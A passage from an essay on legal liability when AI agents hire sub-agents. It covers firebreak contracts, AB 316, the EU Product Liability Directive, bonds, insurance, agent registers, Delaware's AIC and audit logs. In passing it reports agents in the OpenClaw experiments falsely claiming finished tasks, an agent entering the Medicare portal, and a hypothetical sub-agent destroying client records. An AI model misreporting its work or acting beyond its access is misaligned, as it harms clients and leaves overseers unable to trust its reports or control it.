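The idea resembles an old rule in agency law, which governs people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that an agent can typically appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Courts developed this law for people and organisations, so it can bind B but not B's software. It also applies only if B agreed to act on the seed company's behalf, and a court might decide that B merely sold the company a service.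 A firebreak would settle that question in the contract.

Like the lead firm in the staircase example, B would also have a reason to pay for precautions that its contractor would not. Suppose the sub-agent destroys a client's records once in 10,000 jobs, causing a $2 million loss each time, so the expected loss is $200 a job. A trial run on a copy of the data would cost $30 and halve the risk. The sub-agent's operator can lose only $10,000, so the trial run would cut its own expected loss by just 50 cents. It would cut B's by $100, because B has the full $2 million at stake, so B would insist on it.

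The option to stop and ask is the weak point, because B can avoid liability by having its agent ask for approval, and a client who clicks "approve" may take back the risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking, and that a person can end up in a chain merely to absorb liability. The owner of the seed company knows nothing about the sub-agent, so her approval adds no information. She would be safer if B had to tell her who operated the sub-agent and how much that operator could pay, or if B stayed liable despite her approval.

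Competition is also a problem, because B would probably lose customers if it adopted a firebreak alone. Accepting full liability and paying for the trial run would add about $130 to B's cost for each job, while a rival that accepts no liability can still charge $400. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to skip expensive safety checks for this reason, and they want checks to be compulsory for work such as financial transactions and handling health data. The Accord dealt with the same pressure by binding competing brands to the same terms.

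### What California and the European Union have enacted

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the seed company sues B there, B cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent chose the sub-agent on its own.

B can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that the operator was to blame. The law removes an excuse but doesn't decide who must pay. Removing the excuse is still useful, because people in an experiment punished a player less when he let a die choose the unfair split, and an AI agent could be a much more convincing excuse than a die.

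The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for some victims. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or from certain other firms that helped bring the product to market. Victims therefore have a defendant they can realistically sue, which the victims of Rana Plaza and the Ali Enterprises fire struggled to find.

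But the directive protects individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work, so the seed company could not claim under it. A family whose photographs the sub-agent had wiped would have a better case, but would still have to show that the software was defective and caused the loss. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

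Treating the AI developer as a manufacturer partly answers an objection to agency law. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law has no adequate way of dealing with the developer's continuing influence on what an agent does for its user, which Lee calls "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete". If the model behind the sub-agent tends to delete whatever it fails to copy, B and the operator may both have been reasonably careful, yet a firebreak would make B pay for the developer's mistake.

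Lee would keep agency law but adapt it. Kolt thinks agency law offers guidance but is unlikely to provide complete solutions, and also wants new legal and technical infrastructure. The firebreak is still the better rule for the seed company, because B has more money and evidence than she does for suing the developer.

### Bonds, escrow and insurance

A bond would give the operator something to lose. If he had to deposit $500,000 before starting work, the seed company would recover $510,000, or about a quarter of its loss. Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding such bonds in escrow under a smart contract, a program that releases funds when set conditions occur. The job counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a fixed period by posting a matching bond. If the parties cannot settle the challenge automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

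These terms would suit a dispute over a bad translation much better than a disaster. A woman who had just lost $2 million would have to find another $500,000 to make her claim. If she discovered the loss too late, the operator would keep his deposit and his only penalty would be a lower reputation score. OpenAI took about two months to discover that its agent had got into the Australian Medicare portal, so a 30-day period would have expired by then. The seed company's customers, who also lost their orders, could not challenge the job because they had not hired anyone.

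Kolt objects more broadly to using money to control AI agents. Agents do not value money by default, and many of their failures come from incompetence, which no penalty will fix. Programming an agent to care about its own money could give it a conflict of interest with its user.

This is a strong argument against fining the sub-agent, but a bond also affects the operator, who chooses the model and decides whether to test it. In the earlier example, the bond would raise his saving from a trial run from 50 cents to $25.50. The trial run costs $30, so this bond would improve the seed company's compensation without making the job safer. Mortgage sellers who kept a proportional 5% of the risk could similarly save less by checking loans than the checks cost.

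The operator also does not have $500,000. Borrowing it at 8% a year would cost him about $110 a day, which he could hardly afford on a share of a $400 fee. He might pay a surety company to post the bond instead, and the surety would have a reason to inspect his work. Shavell's warning about minimum asset requirements applies here too, because the cost could exclude careful operators who have little money.

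The operator would also be tempted to promise the same bond to several clients, as Tricolor allegedly did with its car loans. If 50 clients relied on one $500,000 bond and a faulty update harmed all of them, each would get $10,000. A smart contract that locked the money for one job at a time would prevent this, but the operator would then need a separate bond for each job he ran at the same time.

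Insurance would spread the cost if the losses were independent. An insurer covering 10,000 operators, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500,000 claim in a year, can expect about ten claims a year, or $5 million. If all the operators use the same model and the whole risk comes from a shared flaw, the average is still $5 million, but there are no claims in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year claims total $5 billion, more than most insurers could pay.

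Some insurers already seem reluctant to cover generative AI. By mid-2026, 2,369 filings to exclude it from cover were in force in 49 American states, according to RSE Magazine's *Delaware*. That is a count of filings rather than policies, so it does not show how many businesses have lost cover. But requiring insurance will achieve little if the policies exclude the harm.

### Registering agents

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a three-tier register of AI agents, which he hopes would give insurers the information they need. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and protects whoever registers it, with limited liability as an incentive to join. Full registration requires a surety bond and an agreed procedure for settling disputes. Werbach expects registration and insurance to encourage each other without a government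 mandate.

The seed company would get $10,000 if the operator had only basic registration, because a unique identifier does not add to his assets. It would get $510,000 if he had full registration with a $500,000 bond. Standard registration might leave the seed company worse off because it limits the operator's liability. If he also owned a $300,000 house, the company might be unable to claim it unless a court found that he had abused that protection.

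Arbel and colleagues agree that the law needs a register but argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents.

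*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary by Arbel and colleagues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, proposes putting owners' names on record and holding owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. It calls for mandatory registration in high-stakes fields such as finance and health care.

Their more ambitious claim is that A-corps would make agents behave better. Whatever its goal, an agent needs resources such as computing power to pursue it. A court that took the A-corp's assets would therefore hinder that goal, which would give an AI manager a reason to choose its sub-agents carefully. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources and close.

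This answers Kolt's point that agents do not care about money for its own sake, but not the point about incompetence. B's agent might pick the sub-agent as carefully as it could and still not recognise that it was faulty. The discipline also comes late, because a badly run A-corp closes only after its clients have borne the losses. The A-corp's more modest benefit, attaching a name and an owner to each action, is more plausible, and it doesn't depend on any theory about what AI agents want.

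### Companies run by AI in Delaware and Argentina

Delaware is considering a company of this kind, though with weaker liability for its owner. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, that an AI agent manages from day to day. Its sole owner, called the member, must keep it adequately capitalised, and the AIC must keep a log of its activities. The member owes the AIC's debts only if he fails to provide enough capital or uses the company for fraud or a willful violation of the law.

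AICs would operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with its own rules. A committee would decide which companies to admit, and officials could suspend them or ask a court to dissolve them. Each AIC would have to tell the parties it deals with that it is an autonomous test entity. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without such a legal framework, AI-run businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI legal services, so both have an interest in the proposal's success.

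The AIC could undo part of a firebreak, because it would give a firm a lawful way to leave its debts with its AI agents, which the firm cannot do at present. If firm B were an AIC with $50,000, its promise to cover the whole $2 million would be worth $50,000. The seed company might argue that $50,000 was inadequate capital for a business that could destroy its clients' records, and that the member should pay the rest. Whether she had to pay would depend on what the regulators and courts considered adequate.

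The required disclosure might not help her either. Her assistant hired B, so the warning that B was an experiment would go to the assistant, and it would reach her only if the assistant passed it on.

Critics have focused on the member's protection. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quoted David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, warning of "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied, "We're not trying to shield liability", and said the aim was to define where liability falls. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reported that Frank Burns, a state legislator, thinks the protection will encourage people to use riskier models. In October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the US House oversight committee, asked the state for its documents on the proposal.

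*AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Fasken, reports that company fees and taxes supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, and that the state is proposing AICs partly for the income. Critics also ask what happens when the damage exceeds an AIC's capital, and whether the state should require insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. A guarantee from a solvent parent would restore what the seed company loses when B becomes an AIC.

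The Delaware draft addresses a gap in existing law with presumptions about what the AI knew and which consequences it intended. If they worked, a company could not avoid a claim that depends on knowledge merely because no human had read its agent's reasoning, as nobody had read the Hugging Face transcripts in time. Fasken considers it uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice. At the end of November 2026, the bill was not yet law and was awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027.

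Argentina's government sent its Congress a similar bill in May 2026. It would recognise an "automated company" that operates without staff and would be liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents cause, according to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told senators that any share company has the same liability, La Nación's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* reported.

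Arbel and colleagues support the liability rule but argue that it "cannot find its defendant", because the bill has no register of agents, no digital keys and no disclosure of owners. A victim would have to work out alone which company's agent had harmed her. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reported that the bill was still under debate and that Patricia Bullrich, leader of the governing party's senators, said in August that they would amend it to require responsible humans.

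### Who owns a company that an AI controls?

A register of owners depends on each company having an owner to declare. In Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025), the researcher Andres Knobel considers cases where this becomes doubtful. Someone who uses AI to invent a false owner still controls the company, so the problem is much like that of an ordinary nominee. The problem is harder when a person sets up a company and lets an AI make all the decisions, because that person owns the company but does not control it. The hardest case is one in which a person asks a free AI model to make money and the model sets up companies on its own, because the person may neither own nor control them.

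Knobel proposes counting anyone who benefits from a company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia already includes people with a right to dividends. He thinks registers would then need details of a company's assets, bank accounts and payments, and that at least one beneficial owner should be liable for harm the company causes. This liability would reverse Delaware's approach, which protects the member in most cases.

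The proposal works best against people who want to spend the profits. An AI-run company could keep its profits for years, or spend them on more computing power, and nobody would have benefited yet. The test also needs a limit, because the seed company benefits from cheap storage but should not count as an owner of B.

Asking who receives the money won't identify someone who sets an agent loose out of spite, because that person gains none. It should still help with criminals who use AI-run companies, since they will presumably want to be paid. AI therefore need not make beneficial ownership "increasingly obsolete", a possibility mentioned in ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in preventing financial crime.

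### Inspecting the logs and the agents

All these remedies require evidence of what the agents did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether a log can supply that evidence. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the chain the auditor recovers.

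Suppose the sub-agent took 1,000 actions. For 990 of them, the log shows all four links: the owner of the seed company, her assistant, B's agent and the sub-agent. For the other ten, it shows only the sub-agent. Attribution completeness is 99%, and the average depth is 3.97 out of 4. But if the deletion is one of the ten, the owner cannot connect it to B and may get only the operator's $10,000. An average is therefore a poor guide, and a useful standard would require a complete chain for every irreversible action.

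The log must also record the facts needed to check whether each rule was followed. If B's contract forbids deleting a file before checking the copy, but the log doesn't record whether anyone checked, an auditor cannot tell whether the sub-agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues prove this formally and note that recording more events does not help if the necessary field is missing.

Logs can be graded by how well they resist tampering. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the next, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Above that, a code links each entry to the one before it, so changing an entry breaks the link. At the highest level, digital signatures let an outsider check the record without trusting the system that produced it.

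A signature shows only that an entry has not changed since someone signed it. In the OpenClaw experiments, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and such a report would still be false if it were signed.

It is safer to have a separate program intercept each action and record it before it happens. Nian and colleagues found that this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, or about 83 seconds over 10,000 actions, so the delay is a poor reason not to keep a log. Connecting the logs of several firms is harder, and Nian and colleagues say that tracing who caused an outcome across a chain of agents remains a largely unsolved problem.

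Tomašev and colleagues suggest a way around this when firms won't share their logs. B would monitor the sub-agent and send the seed company's assistant a signed report on its performance. The assistant would judge only whether B was good at monitoring, perhaps by relying on a certificate from an independent body. B could then keep its suppliers secret if it wanted to.

But B would be inspecting work it was selling. An arranger of mortgage securities had the same conflict of interest when it paid for loan checks and kept the results from investors. B's report would be more trustworthy if B also bore the full loss, because a false report would no longer save it money. Without a firebreak, the seed company would need an auditor B had not chosen.

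Clients could pay into a common fund that assigned auditors at random and sent a second auditor to repeat some of the tests, as in the Gujarat experiment. The reports would help only if someone could act on them, because monitoring, as Kolt notes, finds problems but does not prevent or penalise them. Auditors would also need to check agents more often than inspectors visit factories, because an operator can replace a sub-agent's model overnight, and the previous week's certificate would then describe a different system.

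Human auditors could not keep up with agents at this speed, so other AI systems would have to do much of the checking. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors pose the same risks as the agents they watch, and people may trust the arrangement too much. An auditor that runs on a different model from the sub-agent would at least be less likely to miss the same mistakes.

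### When the operator is anonymous or abroad

So far the operator's name has been known, and he has lived in a country whose courts will hear the case. Suppose instead that the log ends at an account under a false name, or that he lives in a country that will not enforce the judgment. The table shows what the seed company would recover, assuming that the company can prove its claim, that the bond is held where a court or an arbitrator can release it, and that B has enough money to pay if the company can reach it.

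| Remedy | She can reach both the operator and B | She can reach B but not the operator | She can reach neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect log | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| A perfect log and a $500,000 bond | $510,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| A firebreak at B | $2 million | $2 million | $0 |

A firebreak fully protects her from an operator she cannot find, if she can reach B. The bond still pays if both the operator and B have disappeared, because the money was set aside before the harm occurred. The two remedies work well together. If she could reach B but B had only $300,000, a bond and a firebreak together would give her $800,000, even if the operator had vanished.

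A register does little for her here unless someone verifies its entries, because the operator can sign up under a false name or pay a nominee, as owners of shell companies do. But a firebreak gives B a reason to check, since B will have to pay for any damage the sub-agent causes. B may therefore refuse to hire unregistered agents, or demand a bond from those whose operators it cannot identify.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used this threat of refusing business to influence how lenders chose borrowers. B might also withdraw from the work, as some lenders did in Georgia. That would hurt careful operators abroad, who would find it harder to prove themselves.

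None of this works if the owner of the seed company cannot reach B either. She might then claim from the company that supplied her assistant, because she pays it and it is the party most likely to operate where she lives. If the law made the supplier liable, the supplier would have to choose B as carefully as she would want B to choose the sub-agent. It would probably charge more and might let the assistant hire only from an approved list, which would favour large firms.

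The maintainer in the OpenClaw case had no such supplier. He had not hired an agent, so he had no contract that could include a firebreak and no bond to claim. A mandatory register would have helped him only if the agent's operator had registered it, or if some company the agent depended on had refused to serve unregistered agents. An operator who runs a free model on his own computer may not depend on any such company.
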